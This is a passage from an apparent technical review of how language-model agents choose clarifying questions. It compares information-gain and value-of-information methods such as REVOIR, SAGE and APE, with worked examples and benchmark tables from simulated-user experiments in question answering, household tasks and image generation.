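| Dog's hat | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, others | at least 1.92 | 0.5 | at least 0.96 |
| Rabbit's expression | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Dog chasing rabbit | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

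Of these five items, Ag1 would ask about the rabbit's colour. It would never ask whether the dog is chasing the rabbit, because the user has already said so, even though that relation has an importance of 0.9. The scoring works less well for the hat, which the user never mentioned but which scores at least twice as high as the rabbit's expression. Both have an importance of 0.5, so the difference comes entirely from the hat having a longer list of possibilities with more even probabilities.

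Because the formula multiplies its terms, one low number is enough to rule an item out. In the lionhead example, the sun has a probability of 0.3 and an importance of 0.1. Even an attribute of the sun with an importance of 1 and ten equally likely values would score only 0.3 × 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.10. That low score seems right for the sun's attributes, but the formula has no term for the uncertainty about whether the sun is in the picture at all, which is 0.88 bits. It uses the 0.3 only to lower the scores of questions about what the sun looks like.

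Li and colleagues note that if the goal fully determines the answer, the second term in Choudhury and colleagues' formula is zero, so the entropy term alone gives the information gain. For example, if the user has a definite rabbit colour in mind and states it accurately, the information gain from asking about colour is exactly the entropy that Ag1 calculates for it.

The shortcut fails when the user has no definite wish. Someone who has never thought about the dog's coat may choose a style at random, and the agent will treat the reply as a firm requirement. When Choudhury and colleagues' system ignored this possibility and used only the entropy of the answer, GPT-4o's success rate in the celebrity game fell from 86% to 64%. On the task of learning a user's taste in films, the entropy-only version did no better than a model that simply wrote its own questions. Ag1's importance scores may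 offer some protection if the language model gives low scores to details that users tend not to care about.

*Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025), a study of agents that draw diagrams, rejects importance scores as subjective. It estimates probabilities from a large collection of existing diagrams and adds up the drop in entropy without weights. It argues that entropy already contains a kind of weighting, since attributes that vary more in the collection yield more information.

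That argument holds only if people care most about the things that vary most. M R and colleagues give an example where they might not. A user asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, and the assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more, even if the food could vary more. An importance score can at least represent this, although Ag1's parsers would need to get the information about the catalogue from the prompt.

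### Longer lists get higher scores

The formula has another weakness, which follows from arithmetic rather than from an experiment. Entropy grows with the number of values on the list. Ten equally likely breeds have an entropy of log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, while the answer to a yes/no question has at most 1 bit, so the formula always scores the breed higher when the two are equally important.

The importance scores have to be very different to reverse this. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that the user wants a black-and-white picture, and gives that attribute the maximum importance of 1. Its score is 1.00. Ten equally likely breeds with an importance of 0.31 score 1.03, so Ag1 would ask about the breed first, even though a wrong guess about black and white would spoil the whole picture.

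The score also depends on how finely the language model divides an attribute's values. If it splits "brown", with a probability of 0.25, into "light brown" and "dark brown" at 0.125 each, the entropy of the rabbit's colour rises by 0.25 bits and its score by 0.225, even though the user's wishes haven't changed. The instruction to list at least five values for each attribute reduces this effect somewhat by discouraging two-value lists, but five equally likely values still have an entropy of only 2.32 bits, compared with 3.32 for ten.

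Dividing each entropy by the highest value possible for a list of that length would remove the advantage of long lists. Ten equally likely breeds and a yes/no question with equally likely answers would then both score 1. But this overcorrects, because an answer that picks one breed out of ten rules out more pictures than a yes or a no.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that generates several complete solutions that fit the request, instead of separate lists of values. The agent treats the solutions as equally likely and prefers the question that divides them most evenly. With eight candidate solutions, a yes/no question that splits them four and four gains 1 bit of information, and one that splits them seven and one gains 0.54 bits. Splitting "brown" into two shades doesn't change how much the agent gains by asking whether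 the rabbit is brown, unless it changes which solutions the model generates. The method assumes equal likelihood because a language model's preferences may not match the user's, but this also discards any accurate information the model has about which solutions are more likely. A belief graph keeps that information, along with the model's errors.

Another reason the importance scores are a weak correction is that the attribute parser handles one entity per call, so the language model never scores the attributes of different entities side by side. A small difference, such as 0.6 for the dog's coat and 0.5 for the rabbit's expression, may therefore mean little.

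### Multiple-choice and open questions

Ag1 offers the user a choice of likely values and invites another answer if none of them fits. Recognising a suitable option is usually easier than describing one. For example, if the agent offers only the three most likely coat styles, the user can answer with one click 80% of the time and has to type an answer the other 20%. Adding the other two styles would make typing unnecessary if the list is complete, but every user would have five options to read.

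Kobalczyk and colleagues describe the same trade-off. A question with more possible answers can give the agent more information. In the extreme case, the agent could list every solution and ask which one is right, but the user would then have to examine all of them. They recommend a small set of answers that divides the solutions evenly.

A user study in *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) offers some evidence for multiple-choice questions. Participants answered questions from tools designed to identify which computer program a user wants. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others asked participants to type the program's correct output for a given input. People answered the multiple-choice questions slightly faster and 38% more accurately. Much of the difference probably comes from the typing, since the outputs included whole tables. Typing "white" to answer a question about a rabbit is much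 less work, so the benefit of multiple choice should be smaller there.

Options can also help a user who has no preference yet. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with everyday decisions, every clarifying question offered two options, each with a benefit and a downside. For example, a person buying a smart lock had to choose between installing it themselves and having someone else do it. Stating what each option involves helps the user form a preference, which a bare list of options, such as coat styles, does not.

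One answer to an open question can cover several details, including ones missing from the graph. If the agent asks "What should the rabbit look like?", the user might reply that it is old, white and wearing a red bow tie. A multiple-choice question about colour would probably have produced only "white". But the user may leave out the detail the agent most needs, or may not know where to start.

An agent can switch between question formats during a conversation. M R and colleagues describe A-MPQC, a system for design work that asks open, multiple-choice and yes/no questions, which demand different amounts of effort. It adapts its strategy as the user answers or rejects questions. Ag2 and Ag3 could do something similar, because a language model writes the whole question. Ag1 is limited to narrow questions because it chooses a single item to ask about.

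### No price and no stopping rule

Ag1's formula ranks the items but doesn't show whether any of them is worth asking about. Suppose the user has answered questions about the colour, the coat and the hat, and the rabbit's expression now has the top score, 0.46. Ag1 will ask about the expression if turns remain, and would do the same if the top score were 0.05. It also treats a question that takes one click to answer the same as one that needs careful thought.

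A threshold would be simple to add, but it isn't obvious where to set it. The scores are in bits multiplied by importance, and there is no clear way to weigh those units against half a minute of the user's time. Longer lists also raise the scores, so an agent with a threshold would ask more questions whenever its language model happened to write more detailed lists.

The formula also scores only one question at a time. Li and colleagues note that even exact information gain is greedy when used this way, because it measures only the value of the next answer and leaves out later questions and the final score. For example, asking whether the dog and the rabbit are indoors or outdoors yields at most 1 bit of information, but the answer determines whether the agent should go on to ask about trees or furniture. Hahn and colleagues' parser instructions partly account for this by giving higher importance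 to attributes that affect others.

Kobalczyk and colleagues' agent scores a question by its expected information gain minus the expected burden of obtaining the answer, so an easy question can score higher than a more informative one that demands more of the user. If the agent could also choose to ask nothing, with a score of zero, it would stop when no question scored above zero.

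## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

Kobalczyk and colleagues' rule requires a conversion rate between bits and the user's time. No single rate works, because a bit about one detail can matter far more to the result than a bit about another. The value of information avoids this conversion by measuring how much an answer improves the final result, in the same units as the loss from a mistake. A developer can express the burden of asking the question in those units too.

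### Bits and losses in a restaurant booking

Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant. It doesn't know which of eight equally likely tables the user wants, and there is a 10% chance that someone in the party has a food allergy. Choosing the wrong table costs 0.1, and ignoring a real allergy costs 10. The agent can order an allergy-safe menu without asking, which costs 0.5 if nobody has an allergy. Each question costs 0.2.

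With eight equally likely tables, the agent has log₂(8) = 3 bits of uncertainty. If it guesses, it has a 7/8 chance of being wrong, so its expected loss is 7/8 × 0.1, or about 0.09.

Asking about the allergy yields only 0.47 bits on average. The expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 if the agent orders the standard menu and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if it orders the safe one. Without an answer, the agent should order the safe menu, so asking reduces the expected loss by 0.45.

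| Question | Entropy (bits) | Expected loss without asking | Loss once the agent knows | Saving minus the price of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which table? | 3.00 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Any allergies? | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 |

An agent that ranks questions by entropy asks about the table first, even though that question isn't worth asking. With importance scores like those in a belief graph, the agent could ask about the allergy first, but only if the allergy's score were at least 6.4 times the table's.

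The value of a single question can also fall as its entropy rises. If the chance of an allergy were 50%, entropy would peak at 1 bit, but the question would save only 0.25, because the safe menu would be right half the time. The saving is greatest, at 0.48, when the chance is about 5% and the entropy is only 0.28 bits, because the two menus then have the same expected loss and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. If the question costs 0.2, it is worth asking when the chance is between 2% and 60%. Below that range, the agent should accept the small risk of an allergy, and above it, order the safe menu without asking.

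An answer that cannot change the agent's decision has no value. If everything the restaurant serves is free of allergens, asking the user about allergies still removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty but does not improve the decision.

The calculation's weak point is that someone has to supply the losses. If the loss from ignoring an allergy were 1 instead of 10, the standard menu would have an expected loss of 0.1, and the question would no longer be worth asking. An agent that has to guess how bad each mistake would be can misjudge whether to ask even when its probabilities are right.

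### How REVOIR decides

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) carry out this kind of calculation with a language model. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. It starts from a "conversational assistance game", in which a user and an assistant take turns and share one reward, but only the user knows the intent behind the request. The reward is the quality of the result, judged against that intent, minus the costs to the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving a wrong action. The user can set those costs.

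The game has two versions. In one, the assistant's action ends the conversation. In the other, the user can accept or correct the result, and the assistant learns something about the user's intent from a correction, just as it does from an answer.

At each turn, REVOIR first updates its belief, a short list of possible intents with weights. For example, the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. A language model proposes these readings and rates each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far. (The model's internal probabilities could replace the ratings, but typos and text length often distort them.) REVOIR then rescales the ratings to add up to 1, giving weights of, say, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

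REVOIR then estimates the value of acting by having the model draft an answer and score it against every reading. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a draft that covers only the 1947 film has an expected reward of 0.6.

To estimate the value of asking, the model proposes several questions. For each question, it predicts the user's reply under every reading of the request, updates the weights on those readings, drafts an answer, and scores it. "Which version do you mean?" would lead to the right answer every time, so its expected reward is 1. If the exchange has a cost to the user of 0.1, the value of asking is 0.9. REVOIR asks the question because 0.9 is higher than 0.6.

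If the user can correct a wrong answer, the better choice can change from asking to acting. REVOIR approximates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If a correction also lowers the value by 0.1 and leads to the right answer, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, compared with 0.9 for asking. Acting is worth more because a correction takes up the user's time only when the agent has guessed wrong, whereas a question always does. This works for a trivia question because a wrong first answer does little harm. If a wrong answer lowered the value by another 0.3, as a cancelled booking might, acting would be worth 0.84 and REVOIR would go back to asking.

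Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe the value of information as an expected improvement, but the quantity they label "VoI" in their formulas is the whole expected reward after the answer, which is 1 in the Santa example. The classical quantity, which they trace to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), is the gain over acting now. In the same example, that gain is 0.4 without corrections and 0.04 with them. Both versions lead to the same decision because REVOIR then compares its "VoI" with the value of acting. However, a high "VoI" doesn't by itself show that a question is useful, since a question with a "VoI" of 0.9 adds nothing if the agent could expect a reward of 0.9 without asking.

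In theory, a free answer from the user can never make the expected result worse, since the agent could ignore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the best of a fixed set of actions. REVOIR only approximates such an agent, because its weights come from a language model's ratings and it drafts new responses after each reply. For agents that draft new responses, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove only that asking helps on average if the expected benefit is larger than the loss from imperfect drafting.

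Their framework includes expected information gain as a special case. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the agent assigns to the user's true intent, and asking carries no penalty, the advantage of asking over acting equals the expected information gain. An agent that maximises information gain is therefore solving a different task, in which it is rewarded for knowing what the user wants and not for the quality of the result.

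*Value of Information* (2026) describes an earlier method that also simulates answers before choosing a question. A language model estimates the probabilities of the possible intents, then estimates them again after reading an imagined answer. REVOIR adds the comparison with user corrections.

### Results on ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. GPT-4o-mini played a user who had one meaning of the question in mind, and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Agents could ask up to ten clarifying questions.

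Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built two agents to compare with REVOIR. REIGN is a copy of REVOIR that maximises information gain, and the other agent asks questions until entropy falls below a tuned threshold. Using GPT-5.4-mini, both came close to REVOIR in correctness when the agent's answer ended the conversation, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Because REIGN differs from REVOIR mainly in its reward, this is fairly direct evidence that maximising information gain leads an agent to ask questions that don't improve the answer.

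The table gives detailed results for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct is a standard design in which the model reasons in text and decides for itself whether to ask. Each word limit sets the cost of a message, which is 0 up to the limit and then rises to 1 at twice the limit.

| Method (word limits for agent and user) | Questions, no corrections allowed | Correctness | Questions + corrections, when allowed | Correctness |
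|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR (100, 50) | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR (400, 200) | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |
| REIGN (100, 50) | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REIGN (400, 200) | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 + 1.67 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |

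The differences in correctness are small. Even an agent that saw the right answer and restated it in its own words scored only 0.619. REVOIR's advantage is mostly that it needs fewer questions. With the tightest limits and no corrections, REVOIR and REIGN asked roughly the same number, but when the limits were looser, REIGN kept asking and so asked more than REVOIR.

Later questions added little. With tight limits, REVOIR asked roughly two questions and scored 0.042 higher than a direct answer. With loose limits, it asked 3.6 more questions and gained only another 0.016, or about 0.004 per extra question.

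Whether those extra questions are worthwhile depends on how much they burden the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the correctness score for every question or correction and chose the best settings for each method. REVOIR scored highest once the penalty exceeded 0.008, or 0.002 when users could make corrections. With no penalty and no corrections, the best method was an agent that sampled 20 ReAct responses and took a vote, which scored 0.564. It asked 5.6 questions and used about 74,000 tokens per conversation, compared with 11,000 to 22,000 tokens for REVOIR. A single ReAct agent used only 2,600, so REVOIR saves the user effort partly by using more computation.

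The word limits are an odd measure of that effort. Taken literally, the formula counts a one-line question as no effort, however many questions the agent has already asked. A user would probably mind being interrupted a fifth time more than reading a long first question.

The results with corrections fit the theory better. When the simulated user could correct an answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions at all seven word-limit settings, and its total of questions and corrections fell at six of them. REIGN's total rose at every setting. Its reward does not account for the possibility that a quick correction may burden the user less than another question.

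More reasoning did not make ReAct, a generic agent, better at deciding when to ask. With GPT-5.4-mini, it asked very few questions once reasoning effort was set above "low", and its correctness improved only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose its answer rather than to check whether it needed more information.

With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly than with any interactive method, including REVOIR. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions instead of asking which one was meant. The judge did not penalise length, so an answer that covered several readings scored well whichever one the user meant. That is a reasonable strategy when the alternatives fit in a short list, but CondAmbigQA does not measure the effort of reading through them.

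### Results on household tasks

The second test, ADAPT, is closer to the problem of missing details. An agent prepares breakfast in a text simulation with more than 230 objects, for a simulated user with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences that the finished meal satisfies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B and had REVOIR ask all its questions before cooking. The rival agents, whose scores come from the original ADAPT paper, could also ask while cooking.

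They tried two kinds of belief. The first was six complete preference profiles, each with a weight. The second, which they call factored, was 16 separate statements, such as "prefers butter over oil", each with its own probability. The factored version closely resembles a belief graph, which also stores a separate set of probabilities for each detail. In some runs they also gave the model example profiles of the benchmark's known users.

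| Method | Preferences satisfied, known users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions (known, new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0, 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3, 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.8, 9.5 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2, 22.4 |
| REVOIR, complete profiles, no examples | 35.0% | 33.0% | 2.3, 2.0 |
| REVOIR, factored, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0, 2.2 |
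| REVOIR, complete profiles, with examples | 49.5% | 50.2% | 2.4, 2.4 |
| REVOIR, factored, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.1, 2.0 |
| Agent that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0, 0 |

The best version of REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy, which satisfied 43 to 44%. The figure for new users is fairer, because the examples for known users included the profile of the person REVOIR was cooking for.

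The form of the belief accounts for much of this. Without examples, REVOIR with complete profiles did no better than ReAct, although it used the same value-of-information rule. Switching to separate preferences raised its score by more than 16 points. Six profiles cover only a tiny part of the 65,536 combinations that 16 yes-or-no preferences allow. With a separate probability for each preference, the agent can ask about one that is uncertain. Treating details as independent loses connections such as the one between a Samoyed's breed and its colour, but for breakfast preferences this evidently mattered less than covering more combinations.

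ADAPT does not isolate the effect of the value-of-information rule, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not run REIGN on it. An agent with the same factored belief might have done nearly as well by maximising information gain. The penalty per question was also only 0.0005, so the test shows little about how REVOIR behaves when the penalty is high.

### Looking one step ahead

REVOIR assumes that the agent will act right after the next answer, which can make it stop asking too early. Suppose that in the eight-table example, choosing a wrong table now carries a penalty of 1, and the agent can ask only yes-or-no questions, each with a penalty of 0.15. The first question halves the options to four and lowers the expected loss from 0.875 to 0.75. This reduction of 0.125 is less than the penalty for asking, so a one-step agent guesses. But the second question would reduce the loss by another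 0.25 and the third by 0.5, so asking all three would reduce it by 0.875 for a total penalty of 0.45.

Each of these questions has an information gain of 1 bit, so an agent using that measure would ask all three. The measure has the opposite fault, since the agent would ask them even if a wrong table did no harm. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is short-sighted and call for efficient ways to look several steps ahead. They also say REVOIR is not designed for tasks that mix questions with actions throughout, which make up much of agents' work.

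No real user has held a conversation with REVOIR in these experiments. The closest test was a pilot study by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, in which nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They would have accepted 64 of the 71 answers it had accepted, but rejected only eight of the 18 it had rejected. Several of the other ten looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

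Those cases weaken the argument for relying on corrections, because users can correct only the mistakes they notice. If people overlook errors that a simulated user catches, acting first is worth less than REVOIR calculates, especially in long reports or code. The main results did hold for both Llama models tested when the simulated user was imperfect in another way, giving replies such as "Just go with your best guess" to a fifth of REVOIR's questions or answers.

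### Other rules for choosing a question

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply the classical form of value of information to agents that call software tools. Their agent, SAGE, lists possible calls and computes the probability that each is the one the user wants. It treats a parameter the user has specified as certain and gives each permitted value of an open parameter the same probability, which is 1/8 if there are eight values. SAGE scores a question by how much its answer should raise the probability of the best call, minus a penalty if it has already asked about the same parameter. It stops when no question scores at least a tenth of the best call's current probability, when one call is probable enough, or when it reaches a limit on questions. In the paper's tests, the penalty cut the number of questions by 18 to 27%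 and changed accuracy measures by less than 3%. But SAGE counts every wrong call as equally bad. In the restaurant, with eight tables and a yes-or-no field for allergies, the best call starts with a probability of 1/16. Asking about the table raises it to 1/2, and asking about the allergy raises it only to 1/8, so SAGE would ask about the table first. It would then ask about the allergy too, because the penalty applies only to repeat questions about a parameter.

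BED-LLM, a system from Choudhury and colleagues, asks the question with the highest expected information gain. It uses Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing the most useful measurement. Before scoring the questions, it discards any sampled goal that conflicts with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely. Without the discarding step, GPT-4o's success at guessing animals fell from 93% to 25%. The rule treats serious and trivial mistakes alike, and would also start with the restaurant table. It also applies no penalty for asking more questions. The experiments allowed up to 20 in the guessing games and five for film preferences. Bayesian experimental design does allow other measures of usefulness, so a designer could replace information gain with the expected quality of the result.

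*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) leaves the choice to the language model but gives it the numbers it needs. The first test was a puzzle with a prize in one of three boxes. The agent can either commit to a box or open one to check it, and each check multiplies the final reward by a discount such as 0.8. The best policy is to commit if one box has a probability above the discount, and otherwise to check the most likely one. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, followed this policy in 94% of games when it saw the probabilities and in 23% when it did not. With the probabilities but with its reasoning switched off, it followed the policy in 20%.

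In real tasks, someone has to estimate those probabilities first. For factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was of answering without looking anything up. Its stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a correction fitted to other questions reduced the error to 0.03. The best rule is then to search if the chance of a right answer after searching, multiplied by the discount, is at least the chance without searching. The model's average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, much less than in the puzzle. These tests covered searching for documents and checking code, where the correction can draw on many past cases. For questions to users, it would need records of what people turned out to want.

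## Experiments with simulated users in image generation

When Hahn and colleagues tested their three image agents with simulated users, the agent that chose its questions without the belief graph did best.

### How the test works

Each conversation has a target image that the agent never sees. The agent starts with a short prompt for that image, and the simulated user has a detailed caption of it. In each of 15 turns, the agent asks a question and merges the answer into the prompt. Gemini 1.5 plays both the agent and the user, and Imagen 3 generates the images (both are Google models from 2024). The baseline is the image Imagen 3 generates from the short prompt alone.

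Hahn and colleagues used three datasets. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, and ImageInWords pairs images with very long written descriptions. They made the third, DesignBench, to get scenes with strong artistic and design elements. It has 30 scenes, including hand-drawn cartoons, surreal photorealistic pictures and artistic photographs.

They scored the results in four ways:

- Text similarity compares the merged prompt with the detailed caption.
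- Image similarity compares the generated picture with the target.
- VQAScore compares the generated picture with the detailed caption. It is the probability that a model for answering questions about images says yes when the question is whether the picture shows what the caption describes.
- Negative log-likelihood measures how little probability the belief graph gave to the target's actual details, so a lower number is better.

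### The agent without the graph came first

The table gives the VQAScores after 15 turns. The last column divides each agent's score by the baseline's.

| Dataset | No questions | Ag1 | Ag2 | Ag3 | Ratios (Ag1, Ag2, Ag3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.298 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.775 | 1.96, 2.22, 2.60 |
| ImageInWords | 0.371 | 0.506 | 0.570 | 0.662 | 1.36, 1.54, 1.78 |
| DesignBench | 0.353 | 0.685 | 0.855 | 0.955 | 1.94, 2.42, 2.71 |

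All three agents beat the baseline on every dataset, so asking helped however the agent chose its questions. The agents also ranked in the same order each time. Ag1, which applies a formula to the graph, came third. Ag2, whose language model reads the graph and the dialogue, came second. Ag3, whose language model reads only the dialogue and some written principles, came first by about 0.1 and also did best on almost every other automatic metric.

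Hahn and colleagues think Ag2 relied too heavily on the importance scores in the graph, which the language model had estimated poorly. This is plausible because the parser never compares attributes across entities, and a model given "importance 0.9" beside an attribute will probably ask about it, even if it would have asked a better question without the number. Ag1, which relies on the same scores even more, did worse.

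Other explanations are possible. Ag2 and Ag3 have different instructions as well as different inputs, so some of Ag3's lead may come from its written principles. Ag1 can ask about only one item per turn, while an agent that asks a patient simulated user a broader question may collect several details from the caption at once. Running Ag2 on the same graph with the importance scores deleted would help separate these effects.

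Whichever explanation is right, a language model did not need this graph to ask good questions, which weakens the case for building one. The graph is still useful to people, who can read and correct it. The result is weaker evidence about the value of explicit probabilities in general. In the guessing games of Choudhury and colleagues, calculating the information gain worked much better than letting the model choose. However, their system checked its candidate answers against everything the user had said, while Ag1's formula uses the parser's numbers as given.

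### The gain per question

Over 15 turns, each of Ag3's questions raised the VQAScore by an average of 0.032 on COCO, 0.019 on ImageInWords and 0.040 on DesignBench. Most of the gain came from the early questions. Hahn and colleagues report in their introduction that the score doubled within five turns, and the text-based scores levelled off after about ten. If Ag3's score on DesignBench had exactly doubled by turn five, each of the first five questions would have added 0.071 on average, and each of the other ten 0.025.

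The image model also limits the results, as Hahn and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent correctly adds a detail to the prompt but the model doesn't draw it, the detail doesn't improve the image.

Hahn and colleagues claim "at least 2 times higher VQAScore" than standard generation in their abstract, and repeat the claim in the version published at ICML in 2025. Only four of the nine ratios in the table reach 2, though two of Ag1's come close. No agent doubled the score on ImageInWords, where the ratios run from 1.4 to 1.8. When scores are averaged over the three datasets, the claim holds for Ag2 (2.0 times the baseline) and Ag3 (2.3 times), but not for Ag1 (1.7 times).

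A ratio is an awkward way to report VQAScore, because the score is a probability and no method can double a baseline above 0.5. The claimed doubling is possible only because the baseline images, which Imagen 3 generated from a short prompt, matched the long captions so poorly.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated user answers all 15 questions. In a later study by M R and colleagues, people who had a target image in front of them and could stop whenever they liked gave a median of three answers per picture. The scores from the first few turns are therefore a better guide to what a person would get from these agents than the scores at turn 15.

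The test also treats the caption as a complete record of what the user wants. The simulated user answers from the caption and VQAScore compares the picture with it, so an agent gains by asking about anything the caption mentions. A real user might care a lot about the rabbit in the foreground and not at all about the shape of a cloud, but the test can't represent that difference.

Gemini models write the graphs, the questions and the answers, and the simulated user is built like Ag2. The agent and the simulated user may therefore be more similar in which details they mention and how they word them than an agent and a person would be. Ag3 still outperformed Ag2, even though this similarity might be expected to favour Ag2.

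The last problem is that the baseline, Imagen 3, gets only the short prompt, although a language model could easily have expanded it by guessing the missing details. Hahn and colleagues treat prompt expansion as outside their scope, so their table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the user's answers and how much any longer prompt would have brought.

### Guessing the details instead

Later systems do include that comparison. *T2I-Copilot* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can either ask the user about unclear elements of a prompt or fill them in itself, and a setting controls how freely it may invent. A language model first lists the prompt's subjects, attributes and unclear elements. For "An astronaut with a flag patch drifting in space", it would list the flag's country as unclear. (Without clarification, Imagen 3 drew an American flag and the Chinese model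 HunyuanDiT drew a Chinese one.) After the unclear elements are settled, a second component chooses an image model and writes the detailed prompt. A third scores the picture out of ten and triggers another attempt if the score is below eight, up to three times.

Chen and colleagues measured VQAScore on GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts. The base image model was FLUX.1-dev.

| Version | VQAScore |
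|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev alone | 0.745 |
| Automatic, without the component that interprets the prompt | 0.755 |
| Automatic, without the component that checks the picture | 0.805 |
| Fully automatic | 0.813 |
| With human feedback on the pictures | 0.839 |

Interpreting the prompt mattered far more than checking the result. The automatic system gained 0.068 without user help, and human feedback added 0.026. People gave this feedback after seeing a picture, so the last row measures the benefit of comments on a draft rather than of answers to clarifying questions.

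GenAI-Bench compares the picture with the prompt itself, not with a hidden goal. Any flag on the astronaut's patch satisfies the prompt, so a wrong guess about the country doesn't lower the score. The results therefore don't show that guessing brings most of the improvement and asking adds little. The largest gains came on prompts that exclude something, such as a dog without a collar, where the score rose from 0.456 to 0.659 automatically and to 0.716 with feedback. These gains support this reading because the users had already said what they wanted and the image model had failed to follow.

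A fairer test of guessing needs a hidden goal. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* with their system, APE, which asks multiple-choice questions and shows a sample picture for every option. To choose a question, APE has a language model generate several complete versions of what the user might want, and uses them to estimate how uncertain each feature is. It then multiplies each feature's entropy by a weight for how much the feature affects the result, which is close to Ag1's formula.

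The experiments compared APE with the original prompt, with a language model that rewrote the prompt without asking questions, and with a language model that chose its own questions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user for up to 15 rounds, and FLUX.1-schnell generated the images. The tests used DesignBench and 29 professional design tasks from IDEA-Bench, such as logos, posters and interiors. DINOv2 in the table measures how similar the generated picture is to the target.

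| Method | DINOv2, IDEA-Bench | VQAScore, IDEA-Bench | VQAScore, DesignBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.471 | 0.675 | 0.891 |
| Rewritten without asking | 0.513 | 0.675 | 0.890 |
| Language model chooses questions | 0.596 | 0.674 | 0.901 |
| APE | 0.613 | 0.678 | 0.904 |

On the design tasks, rewriting the prompt raised image similarity by 0.042. Asking questions chosen by a language model raised it by another 0.083, and choosing them with APE's formula instead added only 0.017 more. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking questions at all, as in the experiments of Hahn and colleagues. APE's formula scored slightly higher than the language model, whereas Ag1 scored far below Ag3 in those experiments. But the confidence intervals for the formula and the language model are both about ±0.14, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

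VQAScore barely changed on either benchmark, even where image similarity rose by 30%. The DesignBench baseline is 0.891 here but 0.353 in Hahn and colleagues' table, for the same 30 scenes. The two groups used different image models and may have compared the images with different descriptions. VQAScores from different experiments therefore can't be compared, and Hahn and colleagues' large gains depend partly on their setup.

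### Training an agent to ask

M R and colleagues measure most clearly what each question adds, because they know which details are missing. They hid between one and 15 details from each photograph's description and counted how many of them appeared in the assistant's final description. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could ask one question per hidden detail in the main condition.

By guessing alone, the untrained model recovered 14.8% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 13.6%. With questions, the untrained model recovered 27.7% and the trained model 78.2%. Each model asked as many questions as there were hidden details, so these percentages can also be read as details per question. After subtracting the guesses, the untrained model recovered about one extra detail for every eight questions, and the trained model about two for every three.

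This suggests that the missing baseline would not have changed Hahn and colleagues' main result. A language model that expands a prompt can guess only a small share of what a particular user has in mind. It also shows that letting an agent ask questions is not enough, since it can use up the user's patience on questions that reveal almost nothing. Qwen3-8B is much weaker than the largest current models, which may do better before asking any questions.

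Some of the simulated users were impatient and could stop answering at any point. On average, they would answer about two-thirds of the questions if the assistant asked as many as it was allowed. The trained assistant's recovery fell from 78.2% to 69.1% with these users, so it had evidently asked some of its useful questions early. M R and colleagues expected that training with impatient users would teach an assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but it did not, and that version recovered 65.9%.

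They then tested the assistant with 76 people, who wrote their own prompts to recreate a photograph. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture, compared with 4.90 for the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their pictures were also closer to the target. However, the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total (267 words compared with 195), and the number of questions alone overstates the saving.

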